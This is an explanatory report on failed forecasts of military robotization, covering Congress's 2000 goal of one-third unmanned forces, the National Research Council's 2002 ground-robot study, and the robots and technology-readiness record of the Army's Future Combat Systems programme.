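# Failed predictions of rapid military robotization, from Future Combat Systems to 2026

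## What military robotization means and how a forecast of it can be scored

Military robotization is growth in the number or share of a force's vehicles, aircraft and weapons that carry no crew. Examples include a suitcase-sized bomb-disposal robot, a drone whose pilot sits on another continent, and a tank-sized vehicle with a gun. The word for all of them in US law is "unmanned". Since 2000, legislators, defence ministries and generals have repeatedly named a year by which some number or share of a force's machines would be unmanned. Forces have missed most of the targets whose deadlines have passed.

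The American cases begin with the goal of a one-third unmanned force, which Congress wrote into law in 2000, and end with Replicator, the Pentagon's drone initiative of 2023. They also include Future Combat Systems (an Army programme that included ground robots), unmanned strike aircraft and the Robotic Combat Vehicle. The report also covers the armed ground robots that American forces took to Iraq and Russian forces took to Syria, and the war in Ukraine, where robots spread quickly in a different way.

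Anyone forecasting military AI needs a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to learn from, and a base rate, which is how often the predicted outcome happened in those cases. Past targets for adopting military robots can provide both. Officials rarely set numbers and dates for the future of war, but they did for robots, so outsiders can check the results. The comparison is loose because robot targets concern equipment, while most forecasts about military AI concern what a machine will be allowed to decide.

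### One vehicle under three kinds of control

The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) is a study that the Army sponsored to find out which robots it could realistically build. It describes a useful example, a hypothetical small supply carrier for infantry units nicknamed Donkey. The same vehicle could operate under three different arrangements.

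Under remote control, or teleoperation, a soldier steers Donkey from a distance using video from its cameras, and makes all the decisions. The radio link has to work the whole time, so a hill or a jammer that blocks it leaves Donkey stranded. Each Donkey also occupies a soldier whenever it is moving.

A semi-autonomous Donkey does part of the job itself. In the easier version, it follows a soldier or a lead vehicle along a trail of electronic "breadcrumbs". In the harder one, the soldier marks a destination and Donkey goes ahead, choosing its own route across unmarked ground. To do this, it must detect rocks and ditches at 40 kilometres an hour, by day or night, which the committee listed among the abilities still missing in 2002. Donkey relies less on the link here, needing it mainly for the breadcrumbs and for emergencies such as an odd obstacle or an attack. It could also need far fewer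 operators, since the committee wanted software that would let one person run five similar robots.

An autonomous Donkey would receive a mission, such as resupplying three outposts before dawn, and carry it out without further guidance. The committee's benchmark was that vehicles of this class should survive and defend themselves about as well as a crewed vehicle on the same mission. It judged that the perception technology of 2002 was not good enough for militarily useful cross-country driving at tactical speed in combat.

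"Autonomous" is also a stronger word than "automatic". In the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011), an automatic system follows a path set by someone else and corrects for small disturbances. An autonomous system chooses its own behaviour to reach a goal set by a human. A Donkey that followed a buried wire would be automatic.

Mounting a machine gun on Donkey complicates this, because driving and shooting are separate decisions. The Pentagon's official categories cover only the shooting. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, and an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An armed Donkey that drove itself but waited for a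 soldier to pick each target would therefore be a semi-autonomous weapon, while one that a soldier steered by joystick would be an autonomous weapon if its gun picked its own targets.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* likewise says that the categories depend on the operator's role in choosing targets and have little to do with how sophisticated the machine is. In the popular terms it lists, a human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon and "out of the loop" of an autonomous one. In between, a human "on the loop" monitors, and can stop, a weapon that chooses its own targets.

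An operator who sends the gun after one particular column of tanks has selected a target, but one who tells it to shoot any tank of a certain model has not, because the directive's definition of a "specific target group" excludes a general type of target. Few people outside the Pentagon observe such distinctions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, says that writers routinely conflate the categories and that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning.

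### Many robots, little delegation, and the reverse

Delegation means letting a machine decide something, such as where to move or what to fire at, without a human deciding each time. It can rise or fall independently of the number of robots.

In about 2011, the US Air Force had many robots but delegated little to them. It was building up to 65 around-the-clock drone patrols, for which the Department of Defense said it needed 1,750 pilots, or about 27 per patrol. Drone operations required so many people that the department wanted more autonomy largely to save manpower.

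Ukraine shows the same pattern on a much larger scale. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Yet a typical strike by a single small attack drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. Most of these drones become useless when jamming cuts the link to the operator.

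Even this paper uses its terms inconsistently. Bondar and Mande write in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with Russia coming closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. A forecaster who relied only on the second statement would get a different picture of the war.

The opposite case is a force with few robots that delegates a good deal to machines. On a crewed warship, for example, defensive guns may pick out and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves once a sailor has switched them on. The sailor can stop them but does not approve each shot. The Department of Defense exempts such guns from the special high-level review that other autonomous weapons need, provided they fire at objects rather than people and the attack is too fast or too heavy for ordinary handling. A navy with these guns on every ship but no drones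 would score zero on robotization.

A military could delegate the decision to strike without having any robots. If software at a headquarters matched targets to crewed artillery and nobody reviewed the matches, the software would be making that decision. CSIS argues that such software should count as an autonomous weapon and expects it to work without a human in the loop "soon", but gives no date. Official definitions are also changing. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive and required a review every year after that.

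### From the laboratory to the unit

A US weapon normally starts as research on components, which engineers then combine into a prototype and test. If the results satisfy the Pentagon, it approves formal development of a complete system, then production, and finally fielding (the delivery of working equipment to ordinary units). Planners track the early part of this path with technology readiness levels (TRLs), a scale from 1 to 9. In the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels*, level 1 means someone has observed and reported the basic principle, level 4 that a component works in a laboratory, level 7 that a full-scale prototype has performed in a relevant environment, level 8 that the completed system has been tested and demonstrated, and level 9 that the system is in operation.

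A robot that works in a demonstration is still far from being fielded. If Donkey completes a test course in front of visiting generals, with its designers standing by, it may be at level 6 or 7, but the army still has no production line for it, no spare parts, no trained mechanics and no unit that has worked out how to use it. The National Research Council warned that even after every technology in a ground robot had reached level 6, much work would remain to make the parts function together, and it expected this integration to be the hardest technical problem. The Department of Defense also separates demonstration from fielding. Its directive defines fielding as operational use, which excludes testing, exercises and experiments.

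*Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Pentagon's major weapon programmes now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The Pentagon has a faster route, meant to last no more than five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, and some have ended with nothing fit to field. Large production runs don't guarantee an operational capability either. A separate GAO report of June 2026 described an augmented-reality headset for soldiers that the Army had produced in the thousands, over eight years and three attempts, without delivering one.

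### What a score has to record

Scoring a forecast requires knowing who made it and when, what quantity it named and by what date, and what that quantity was a share of. This last item, the denominator, causes more problems than the others.

In 2010, the chief of a hypothetical army announces that a third of its ground vehicles will be unmanned by 2020. In 2020, the army has 400 crewed combat vehicles, 200 robot combat vehicles, 2,000 crewed trucks and 1,100 small robots for bomb disposal.

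| What counts as a ground vehicle | Unmanned | Total | Share unmanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat vehicles only | 200 | 600 | 33% |
| Combat vehicles and trucks | 200 | 2,600 | 8% |
| Combat vehicles, trucks and bomb-disposal robots | 1,300 | 3,700 | 35% |

The chief's forecast was right, badly wrong, or right by a small margin, depending on how it is scored, even though the army has the same vehicles in each case. The table also doesn't show whether these robots make their own decisions.

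Documents can change the denominator of a target without noting the change. The National Research Council wrote in 2002 that Congress had "mandated" that at least one of every three future Army systems be unmanned. Congress had set a goal, and for ground forces it covered operational combat vehicles. "Future Army systems" could include aircraft and exclude every old tank still in service.

The change from "goal" to "mandated" shows why a score also needs to record what kind of statement the forecast was. A prediction is what its author expects to happen. A plan comes with a programme and usually a budget, and can fail because somebody cancels the funding. A manufacturer's sales claim deserves less weight because the manufacturer has a product to sell. Legislators and generals also set goals mainly to push a reluctant institution. Such a goal may have its intended effect even if the number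 is never reached, so counting it as a failed prediction would be unfair to the people who set it, though anyone who later quoted it as a forecast has less of an excuse.

Scorers also have to decide what counts as a prediction coming true, and even a careful study can use a surprisingly generous standard. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from works published between 1990 and 2000 and asked Army scientists to grade them. A statement counted as entirely true if, anywhere in the developed world, the system had reached TRL 8, was on sale, or was in operational use, even as an experiment. One statement predicted that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned. The paper prints eight graders' marks for that statement, and six of the eight gave it full marks.

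Kott and Perconti set a low bar because they wanted to test forecasts of engineering, and fielding also depends on politics, since armies often wait for a war before they buy in quantity. The rule is sound for that purpose, but it cannot settle a claim about the make-up of a force, because one working robot tank in one country would satisfy it even if every army's share of unmanned tanks stayed near zero. They also removed caveats from the original forecasts, changing "possible, if research succeeds" to "will be available", which makes grading easier but makes some cautious writers look bolder than they were.

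Scoring also requires a rule for late forecasts. An earlier study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti review, counted a technology forecast as successful if the event came within 30 percent of the forecast's time span, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years. Even with that allowance, only about 38 or 39 percent of forecasts reaching up to ten years ahead succeeded, and 14 percent of longer ones. For targets with a set date, it is more informative to report the delay, from that date to the date the target was met, or to the present if it is still unmet. Counting the delay on unmet targets matters because programmes in trouble sometimes stop publishing new dates, as GAO found several major weapon programmes had done in 2026.

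A target that is not yet due shows how much these details matter. On September 30, 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread robotic and autonomous equipment across the armed forces (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Two months later, Owen West and Max Strasiser, the officials setting up the command, set a deadline of October 1, 2027, for it to reach initial operational capability, the point at which it can begin limited work. They gave the date in a memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

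The statement is a plan, and its authors, date and deadline are clear. But the target doesn't specify a number of robots, so there is no denominator for scoring it, and the command could meet its deadline with a commander and staff but no additional drones. The target also depends on Congress, because a new unified command requires a law, although West and Strasiser wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing authorities if Congress doesn't pass one.

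## The 2000 law that set a goal of one-third unmanned

Unlike the plan for the Autonomous Warfare Command, the first big American target of this century included numbers. In October 2000, in section 220 of the annual defence authorization act, Congress made it "a goal of the Armed Forces" that one-third of the "deep strike" fleet, the aircraft that attack targets far inside enemy territory, be unmanned by 2010, and one-third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Journalists, companies and officials have quoted the two fractions ever since, but few mention the definitions a page or two later in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 106–398* (2000), which make the goal much smaller than it sounds.

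### Where the goal came from

The idea came from John Warner, a Virginia Republican and former Navy secretary who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. He explained it in a March 2000 interview with National Journal, carried in Government Executive's *Senate chairman pushes unmanned warfare* (2000). His main reason was to avoid casualties. He counted almost half a million American dead in the Second World War, over 35,000 in Korea, more than 50,000 in Vietnam, and no combat deaths in Kosovo, where NATO had fought Yugoslavia from the air in 1999. He thought the country would never again accept losses on the old scale, so machines would have to take over the riskiest missions. He also hoped that robots would attract young recruits who wanted to learn high technology.

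Warner was open about using the dates to apply pressure. He admitted that they "are a challenge", and he expected the services to design new vehicles from scratch because he doubted that anyone could convert existing planes and tanks. But every so often, he said, somebody had to fire a shotgun "into the heavens to get somebody's attention". Cole (2000), in *Warplanes*, also quotes him as calling this "laying down a marker".

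James Schlesinger, defense secretary from 1973 to 1975, had told Warner that the Air Force resisted stealth technology simply because it belonged to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Warner therefore meant to give DARPA the money again. His committee's staff director, Les Brownlee, was reassuring the Air Force that pilots would keep their jobs. One of Brownlee's ideas was a two-seat fighter whose second crew member would control an unmanned plane flying alongside and fire its weapons.

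Warner first spoke of $200 million to $300 million. In May the Senate Armed Services Committee (2000) added $246.3 million to the defence bill for the initiative and tied it to the lessons of Kosovo. Negotiations with the House cut this to $146.0 million, according to the committee's *Senate and House Complete Conference on National Defense Authorization Bill* (2000). The final law reserved $100 million of DARPA's funds for its joint demonstration programmes with the services.

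The $146.0 million was research money, less than 0.05 percent of the bill's $309.9 billion total and too little to buy a fleet. Philip Condit, the chief executive of Boeing, had raised this problem in March. He told National Journal that unmanned bombers and tanks would not be difficult to develop and test. It would be hard to pay for producing them in quantity, he said, because payments for three new crewed fighters were about to come due.

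### What counted as unmanned

Congress's goal did not require autonomy. It refers to "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", and a machine qualified whether it was autonomous, semi-autonomous or remotely controlled. In a July speech, Warner asked only for "remotely operated" aircraft and vehicles (*Unmanned Combat Vehicle Initiative*, Congressional Record, 2000). An army could have met the goal with soldiers steering every robot and firing every shot. The goal therefore concerned only robotization, and the failure to meet it is not evidence of how fast armies delegate decisions to machines.

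The definition also required that users be able to recover a machine and send it out again, which excludes cruise missiles. Kent Kresa, the chief executive of the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, counted them as unmanned in an article that Warner placed in the record that July. Kresa called the goals "reasonable aspirations" and cited a four-day bombing campaign against Iraq in December 1998, in which cruise missiles made 72 percent of the strikes, up from 6 percent in the first four days of the 1991 Gulf War. He read this as a fundamental shift to unmanned strike, and quoted the Air Force's chief of staff as saying that a cruise missile is an unmanned aircraft on a one-way trip. By his count, American strikes had passed the one-third mark two years before Congress set it. Under the law's definition, however, none of those missiles qualified, and neither would the self-destroying attack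 drones that Russia and Ukraine now use in large numbers.

Section 220 also didn't order any purchases or set a penalty for missing the dates, though several later accounts call it a "mandate", including RoboticsTomorrow's *Deadline Is Here for 2001 Congressional Mandate to DoD* (2015). Its firm requirements were the reserved money and a report from the defense secretary, due on January 31, 2001. He had to give a schedule and budget for each demonstration programme and estimate what each service's unmanned strategy would cost through 2030. Congress evidently didn't think the Army's existing plan was enough, because he also had to show how the Army would get from that plan to one "capable of meeting the goal".

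### The aircraft half, worked out

For the 2010 goal, the fleet consisted of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft that the Air Force planned, as of 2000, to have in 2010, plus "at least 30" unmanned combat aircraft able to penetrate an enemy's working air defences. This definition is odd because it assumes that the unmanned aircraft will be available.

For one-third of the whole fleet to be unmanned, the Air Force would need one unmanned aircraft for every two crewed ones. The minimum of 30 unmanned aircraft would therefore be enough only if the fleet had 60 or fewer crewed aircraft.

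Manufacturers built 59 production F-117s and 21 B-2s, so there could not have been more than 80 crewed aircraft. With 80, the Air Force would have needed 40 unmanned aircraft to reach one-third, and the minimum of 30 would have made up only 27 percent of the total. Any crewed aircraft lost or retired from the plan before 2000 would reduce the requirement, though never below 30, so "one-third of deep strike aircraft" meant between 30 and 40 unmanned aircraft.

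The number was modest, but the machines were hard to build, because slow patrol drones that could survive only in undefended skies did not count. In 2010 the Air Force had none that qualified. But it was quickly expanding its drone patrols during the same period, so a forecaster who looked only at the missed target would have underestimated the growth of military drones.

### The ground half and its vanishing denominator

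The definition for ground vehicles is even narrower. By "operational ground combat vehicles", the U.S. Congress meant only those that the Army acquired through Future Combat Systems, its programme for a new generation of lighter vehicles. Tanks and troop carriers already in service did not count, so the Army could have kept thousands of crewed tanks and still met the goal, provided that one in three of its new vehicles had no crew.

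The Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009, before the program had delivered any of its combat vehicles. In 2015 there were therefore no vehicles to count, manned or unmanned, so the unmanned share was undefined and, on a literal reading of the goal, the Army neither met it nor missed it.

Few writers have read the goal literally. The Congressional Research Service (2006) quoted it correctly, but within weeks of Warner's interview, Cole had merged its two halves into one-third of all aircraft and vehicles by 2015. An article carried by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, later changed it to 30 percent of all Army vehicles, which would include every supply truck. These broader versions make the failure look far bigger, because robots would have had to replace a large part of an existing fleet rather than fill a third of the orders in one new programme.

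Still, Warner clearly hoped that a substantial share of the Army's fighting vehicles would actually be unmanned, and the US Army of 2015 was nothing like that. It seems fair to record the ground goal as missed in spirit, while noting that the legal version had lapsed.

### The engineers' estimate in 2002

Two years after Warner's interview, the Army had a more careful forecast from a National Research Council committee. The committee had devised four example robots, including the supply carrier Donkey, each representing a class of vehicle. For each robot, it estimated when the necessary technologies would reach TRL 6, the level at which a component has worked in a relevant environment. The dates are US fiscal years.

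| Example robot | Its job | How it is controlled | TRL 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | Searching buildings and tunnels | Remote control | 2005 |
| Donkey | Carrying supplies for a small unit | Semi-autonomous | 2009 |
| Wingman | Scouting and supporting fire | Autonomous | 2015 |
| Hunter-Killer | Finding and attacking targets as a team | Autonomous and networked | 2025 |

The committee called these the "most optimistic" dates from a purely engineering point of view. The dates depended on each robot building on the one before and on researchers closing every gap on time, including those the committee had marked as difficult and risky. The committee also expected software work to add three or more years before fielding. If those years came after TRL 6, a Wingman could not have reached ordinary units before about 2018.

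By 2015 the Army could at best have hoped for remote-controlled robots, robots that followed a leader or drove themselves to a marked spot, and perhaps a promising Wingman prototype. The first two kinds would have met Congress's definition of unmanned if the Army bought them as combat vehicles, so the goal was not impossible on the committee's own dates. But reaching it would have meant filling a third of the new fleet with machines that needed a lot of human help.

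The committee mainly doubted robots' perception, meaning the sensors and software a robot uses to work out what is around it. Rocks and ditches in Donkey's way were one problem, but the National Research Council also found "essentially no capability" on unstructured roads. Nobody had evaluated off-road perception in unknown terrain, at night, in bad weather or in smoke. The committee concluded that developers of unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) had to perfect perception "or UGV systems will prove a liability on the battlefield".

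It also explained why people who had watched demonstrations might be more hopeful. Technologies looked advanced when engineers tried them in good weather, on ground they knew, with the difficult obstacles removed and no enemy interfering. The committee rated the same technologies significantly less mature for a real battlefield. There were also no agreed measures of performance. Demo III, a Pentagon robotics project of the time, had probably improved on its predecessor, Demo II, but the committee saw no way to know without statistically valid test data.

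The National Research Council noted that even rudimentary unmanned aircraft had taken more than 40 years to develop, although aircraft operate in a relatively simple environment. A ground robot has to cope with mud, bushes, people lying down and other vehicles.

Staffing was the other disappointment. Advocates often assume that a robot saves the soldiers who would have been inside it, but the committee found no compelling argument that ground robots would let the Army fight with fewer people in the period it was considering. Without better perception and tactical skills, each vehicle was likely to need about four people or more to operate and maintain it, as small drones already did. Only in 2025 or later did the committee expect the ratio to come close to one soldier per robot. (Its hope that one operator might run five Donkeys covered the driving and left out the mechanics.)

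The law had a weakness because remote control, the easiest technical route to one-third unmanned, also required the most soldiers. An army could have met the target that way and ended up with more people supporting its vehicles than before. The soldiers would have been safer, which was Warner's main concern and the committee's compelling reason for having ground robots at all. But the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, which represented the future users, was sceptical of the promised benefits, and the committee thought this scepticism was justified when advocates talked of replacing soldiers.

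### Politicians, officials and engineers compared

Warner's goal was not met, but he had set it mainly to encourage progress. According to *Senators Love Robots* (2006), a Military.com column, "Nobody expected it to happen, literally." That understates how confident some of the people around him were. Paul Hoeper, the assistant secretary in charge of buying the Army's weapons, told National Journal in 2000 that developing unmanned ground vehicles by 2015 would not be a problem. Kresa wrote of unmanned systems, "We can do it", and thought that the greatest obstacle might be the military's past experience and habits. Both men knew far more about weapons programmes than most senators, and both were more confident than Warner, who called his dates a challenge.

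Kresa and Hoeper also had reasons to express confidence in public. Kresa's company stood to sell the machines. Hoeper's Army was trying to become light enough to reach distant wars quickly, and he thought the fastest way to cut weight was to remove the armour that protects a crew.

Hoeper expected trouble later, once the Army had the robots. He compared them to the equipment of the American Civil War, when generals had accurate rifled cannon, observers in balloons and the telegraph, but never combined them to hit an enemy from safely behind the lines. He predicted that the Army would probably start by using robots just like crewed vehicles, until "some bright captain or lieutenant colonel" worked out better tactics. He may well be right about how armies learn, but his prediction went untested in the programme he was discussing because the vehicles never arrived.

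The engineers of 2002 made a more accurate forecast. They found that the Army's programme gave no basis for including highly autonomous ground robots in the first version of Future Combat Systems, and none went into service with it. They also identified perception as the first problem to solve, rather than blaming military culture.

The committee's record has flaws, however. Its chair and three of its members also sat on an Army task force that concluded in early 2002 that robots of Donkey's class could join Future Combat Systems by 2009. They did not, and the programme ended that year. The roadmap is also hard to prove wrong, because its dates applied only if the Army closed every gap on time. The comparison with Warner is uneven too, since the committee had more information and two more years to gather it.

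Still, the comparison suggests that "experts" is too broad a category for deciding whom to believe. The official who wanted the vehicles and the contractor who hoped to build them were optimistic about 2015, but the committee assigned to check whether the technology would be ready was not.

It is harder to judge whether the goal encouraged the development of unmanned systems. Warner got more than half of the money his committee had proposed. In early 2002 the contractor managing Future Combat Systems asked industry for three kinds of ground robot, ranging from one that a soldier could carry to a six-ton armed vehicle. But Army leaders had been enthusiastic about robots before the law passed, and might have asked for them anyway. In 2006 the Senate committee's version of the defence bill went further, proposing that any new programme for a crewed system first certify that an unmanned one could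 not meet the requirements.

### The Army concedes in 2015

Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says* reports that Heidi Shyu, who held Hoeper's old job as the Army's acquisition chief, said on April 21, 2015, that the Army would fall well short of the ground goal. She called the one-third target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and too technically difficult.

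Her explanation supports what Condit said about money and what the National Research Council said about engineering. It counts against Hoeper's view that development would be no problem and Condit's view that the technology could come relatively quickly.

Troy Takach, chief executive of the robotics company Kairos Autonomi, disagreed. That July, in the article that called the goal a mandate, he told RoboticsTomorrow that "the technology for unmanned ground vehicles exists today". He was right in the sense that engineers had been driving vehicles by remote control for years. But he was promoting his company, and a working vehicle doesn't prove that an army can afford hundreds of them or use them in a fight. Shyu also said the Army had found robots useful for certain missions, such as neutralizing roadside bombs.

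## Future Combat Systems and its ground robots

Congress had tied its goal for ground vehicles to a single programme, Future Combat Systems. The Army started the programme in May 2003 and planned to equip 15 brigades with it, about a third of its active force. Robots were a minor part of the design, which centred on a family of light manned vehicles and a radio network connecting every vehicle, drone, sensor and soldier in a brigade.

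The Army wanted light vehicles because its tanks weighed about 70 tons and took weeks to reach a distant war by ship. It hoped to replace them with vehicles of around 20 tons that could fly in a C-130 transport plane. A vehicle that light cannot carry enough armour to survive a direct hit from a tank, so the brigade would have to avoid being hit. Its drones and sensors would find the enemy first, the network would pass on the location, and someone would fire from a safe distance. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) sums this up as replacing mass with superior information. If an enemy still managed to fire, a device on the vehicle would destroy the incoming rocket in flight, and the armour would have to stop whatever got through.

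By 2009 the programme had 14 systems, including eight manned vehicles on a common chassis, two kinds of drone and several ground robots. Boeing and its partner, Science Applications International Corporation, managed the programme and chose the main subcontractors. Army officials said they lacked the people and flexibility to run something so complex on the timetable their chief of staff had set.

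### The robots on order

*Future Combat Systems Unmanned Ground Vehicles (UGVs)*, part of the Pentagon test office's report for fiscal year 2004, described the planned robots, which came in three sizes. A soldier would carry the smallest, the Small Unmanned Ground Vehicle (SUGV), in a backpack. The Multifunction Utility/Logistics and Equipment vehicle (MULE), about as heavy as a large pickup truck, would accompany foot soldiers. The largest, the Armed Robotic Vehicle (ARV), would have an assault version and a scouting version.

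| Robot | Weight in pounds | Equipment | Planned number |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUGV | About 30 | Up to ten interchangeable kits, such as mine detectors | Up to 1,215 |
| MULE, support versions | 5,000–7,000 | Cargo space, mine-clearing gear or a radio relay | About 900 |
| MULE, armed version | 5,000–7,000 | Two Javelin anti-tank missiles and a .50-calibre machine gun | About 300 |
| ARV, both versions | 10,000–20,000 | Four missiles and a 30 mm gun, or surveillance sensors | 675 |

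The Army expected to pay about $30,000 for each SUGV and $5 million for each ARV, excluding the ARV's weapons and sensors. In 2004 it did not expect complete prototypes of any of the robots until fiscal 2008 or 2009. As of 2009, the first equipped brigade was scheduled to be ready for operations in 2015, the year of Congress's deadline.

The MULE would do roughly the same job as Donkey. The ARV was closer to Wingman, which the National Research Council had expected to reach TRL 6 in 2015 at the earliest. The Army therefore planned to have such robots in a working brigade at about the time the engineers hoped for a successful prototype.

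The SUGV fell short of its specification, although the programme called it the "easy" class and nobody had worried much about it. Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan were already using similar robots to explore caves and deal with explosives, and the test office thought the main problems were practical ones, such as who would own and carry ten different kits. The robot had to run for six hours between battery changes at any temperature from minus 25 to 120 degrees, but GAO found that it could run for no more than 5.4 hours in ideal conditions. The Army also wanted to store it at 60 degrees below zero, but at that temperature the motor lubricant decomposed and the battery became useless, so the Army decided to store the batteries separately.

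These are ordinary engineering problems, and a robot that runs for 5.4 hours is still useful. The MULE had more serious trouble. A design review in December 2007 found critical problems with reducing its weight, which the Army took ten months to resolve. All these problems concerned the vehicle itself and were separate from whether it could drive across a field.

### Whether the plan added up to one-third

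The Army's 2004 list adds up to 3,090 robots, or 206 for each of the 15 brigades. The goal was for a third of the Army's new vehicles to be unmanned, which means one robot for every two manned vehicles. If the Army had built everything on the list, it would have met that goal as long as each brigade had no more than 412 manned vehicles.

The law refers to "ground combat vehicles", a term that is hard to apply to the SUGV, a 30-pound machine carried in a backpack. Without the SUGVs, each brigade would have had 125 robots, enough to balance only 250 manned vehicles.

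In the mid-2000s, the Army planned to give each brigade about 320 manned vehicles, or 4,800 across all brigades. The plan would therefore have passed only with the small robots included.

| What counts as a robot | Robots | Unmanned share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the 2004 list | 3,090 | 39% |
| Everything except the SUGV | 1,875 | 28% |
| Only the ARV and the armed MULE | 975 | 17% |
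| The list after the Army dropped the ARV | 2,415 | 33% |
| The same, without the SUGV | 1,200 | 20% |

The third row comes closest to counting what most people would picture as fighting robots. It slightly understates their share because it leaves out robots that carry supplies but includes manned ambulances and recovery vehicles. Removing those manned vehicles would raise the share by only a percentage point or two.

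So the Army never had a plan that would clearly have met the goal as Warner seems to have intended it. Even in 2004, early in the programme and before any cancellations, it could reach one-third on paper only by counting a backpack robot the same as a tank. A forecaster could have learned a good deal about whether the Army would hit the target from what it planned to buy, without predicting how quickly robotics would advance.

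The last two rows show the programme after early 2007, when the Army cut it from 18 systems to 14 and dropped both versions of the ARV. In both rows, the other quantities are assumed to be unchanged. By 2009 the Army's list of core systems no longer included the radio-relay MULE either. If the Army did not replace it with other MULEs, the share would be slightly lower still.

### A shared driver for the large robots

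The Army paid for one Autonomous Navigation System (ANS) that all the classes of robot could use, rather than have each manufacturer develop its own. Its main sensors were a camera and a laser that measured the distance to whatever was in front of the vehicle. Software had to use their data to work out which ground was safe to cross and steer accordingly. The ANS would have automated driving, but it had no part in deciding when to fire.

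Sharing a system saves money, and an improvement to it helps every robot. But sharing also meant that a delay in the ANS would hold back every large robot in the programme, even if the vehicles themselves were progressing well.

In 2002 and 2003, the Army Research Laboratory tested how mature the robots' driving technology was and how much mental work an operator still had to do. It had no ARV, so it used experimental unmanned vehicles as stand-ins, in deserts and on snow-covered ground. The vehicles navigated a variety of courses, but a human had to step in about once every two kilometres, or roughly every 20 minutes. In daylight they could travel cross-country at only a quarter of the speed of manned vehicles.

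Two kilometres in 20 minutes is 6 kilometres an hour, a brisk walk. The National Research Council wanted Donkey to spot obstacles while moving at 40 kilometres an hour. A robot at walking pace could perhaps follow infantry, but it could not keep up with a column of armoured vehicles, where the ARV belonged.

A brigade with 125 large robots, all moving and each needing help every 20 minutes, would also have faced 375 calls for help an hour, or about one every ten seconds. We don't know from the trials how long each intervention took, and a brigade would rarely have all its robots moving at once. Still, a robot that drives itself 95 percent of the time needs someone available for the rest, and with calls that frequent the Army would have needed many people standing by.

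DARPA publicly tested the same skill in March 2004 with its Grand Challenge, in which driverless vehicles raced across the desert for a cash prize. No entrant completed more than 8 miles of the 142-mile course. The test office cited this result and the Army's trials as evidence that mobility was the "most overarching challenge" for the larger robots.

Driverless vehicles then improved quickly on race courses. In October 2005, 19 months after the first Grand Challenge, five vehicles finished the second, a course of 132 miles. The 2004 race was therefore poor evidence that the problem would last for decades. But the racers followed a marked route that their teams received shortly before the start, and they did not come under fire. A MULE would have needed to go wherever the infantry went, including through woods and rubble.

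It would also have needed what engineers called tactical behaviours, such as responding to the loss of its radio link, escaping from an ambush and avoiding harm to its own side. Stopping in the open after losing the link may be the worst choice. The test office listed all of these behaviours as unsolved in 2004, and added that testers had yet to work out how to measure them once they were built.

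Five years later the Pentagon's standard for the ANS was still modest. GAO published the criteria for the programme's major 2009 review. The criterion for the large ground robots required the contractors to have "built" engineering demonstrators of the vehicles and the ANS, but it did not specify a speed, a distance or a number of interventions, so a demonstrator that could barely move would have met it.

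### GAO's count of immature technologies

The best-known measure of the programme's progress was the Army's ratings of its critical technologies, which GAO reported each year. The Army wanted all of them to reach technology readiness level (TRL) 6, but the preferred level under Pentagon policy was TRL 7 before a programme began full development.

| Date | TRL 7 or above | TRL 6 | TRL 5 or below | Technologies rated |
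|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme start, 2003 | 0 | 10 | 42 | 52 |
| August 2006 | 1 | 34 | 11 | 46 |
| July 2007 | 2 | 30 | 12 | 44 |
| January 2009 | 3 | 37 | 4 | 44 |

In 2003 the Army began building a system of systems with four-fifths of its key technologies below its own lowered standard and none at the level the Pentagon preferred. By 2009 the number of immature technologies had fallen from 42 to 4, partly because the Army removed technologies from its assessments in 2006 and 2007. Between 2007 and 2008 the Army lowered its ratings of two parts of the radio network, a set of protocols and a way of sending large amounts of data, from TRL 6 to TRL 5. In 2009 independent reviewers had yet to confirm the ratings of 13 of the 37 technologies at TRL 6.

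The Army projected faster progress than it had achieved. It had brought three of the 44 technologies to TRL 7 in the previous six years, but it expected six to be at that level in 2011 and all 44 by its production decision in 2013.

GAO's counts of mature technologies barely measure the program's robots. The full list of critical technologies had 54 entries, ten of them unrated, and none was named for autonomous navigation. It had entries for mine detection, for coordinating manned and unmanned vehicles, and for the ducted fan that lifted the smallest drone. The Army could have reported all 44 rated technologies as mature while its robots still stopped for help every two kilometres. Writers who cite the counts to show that the robots were immature are probably right, but the counts are weak evidence for that claim.

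### From $92 billion to cancellation

When the programme started in 2003, the Army estimated its cost at $92 billion and hoped to have a first unit operating by the end of 2010. The Army had not fully defined the individual systems or how they would work together. To save money, it had already deferred some of them, including the ARV.

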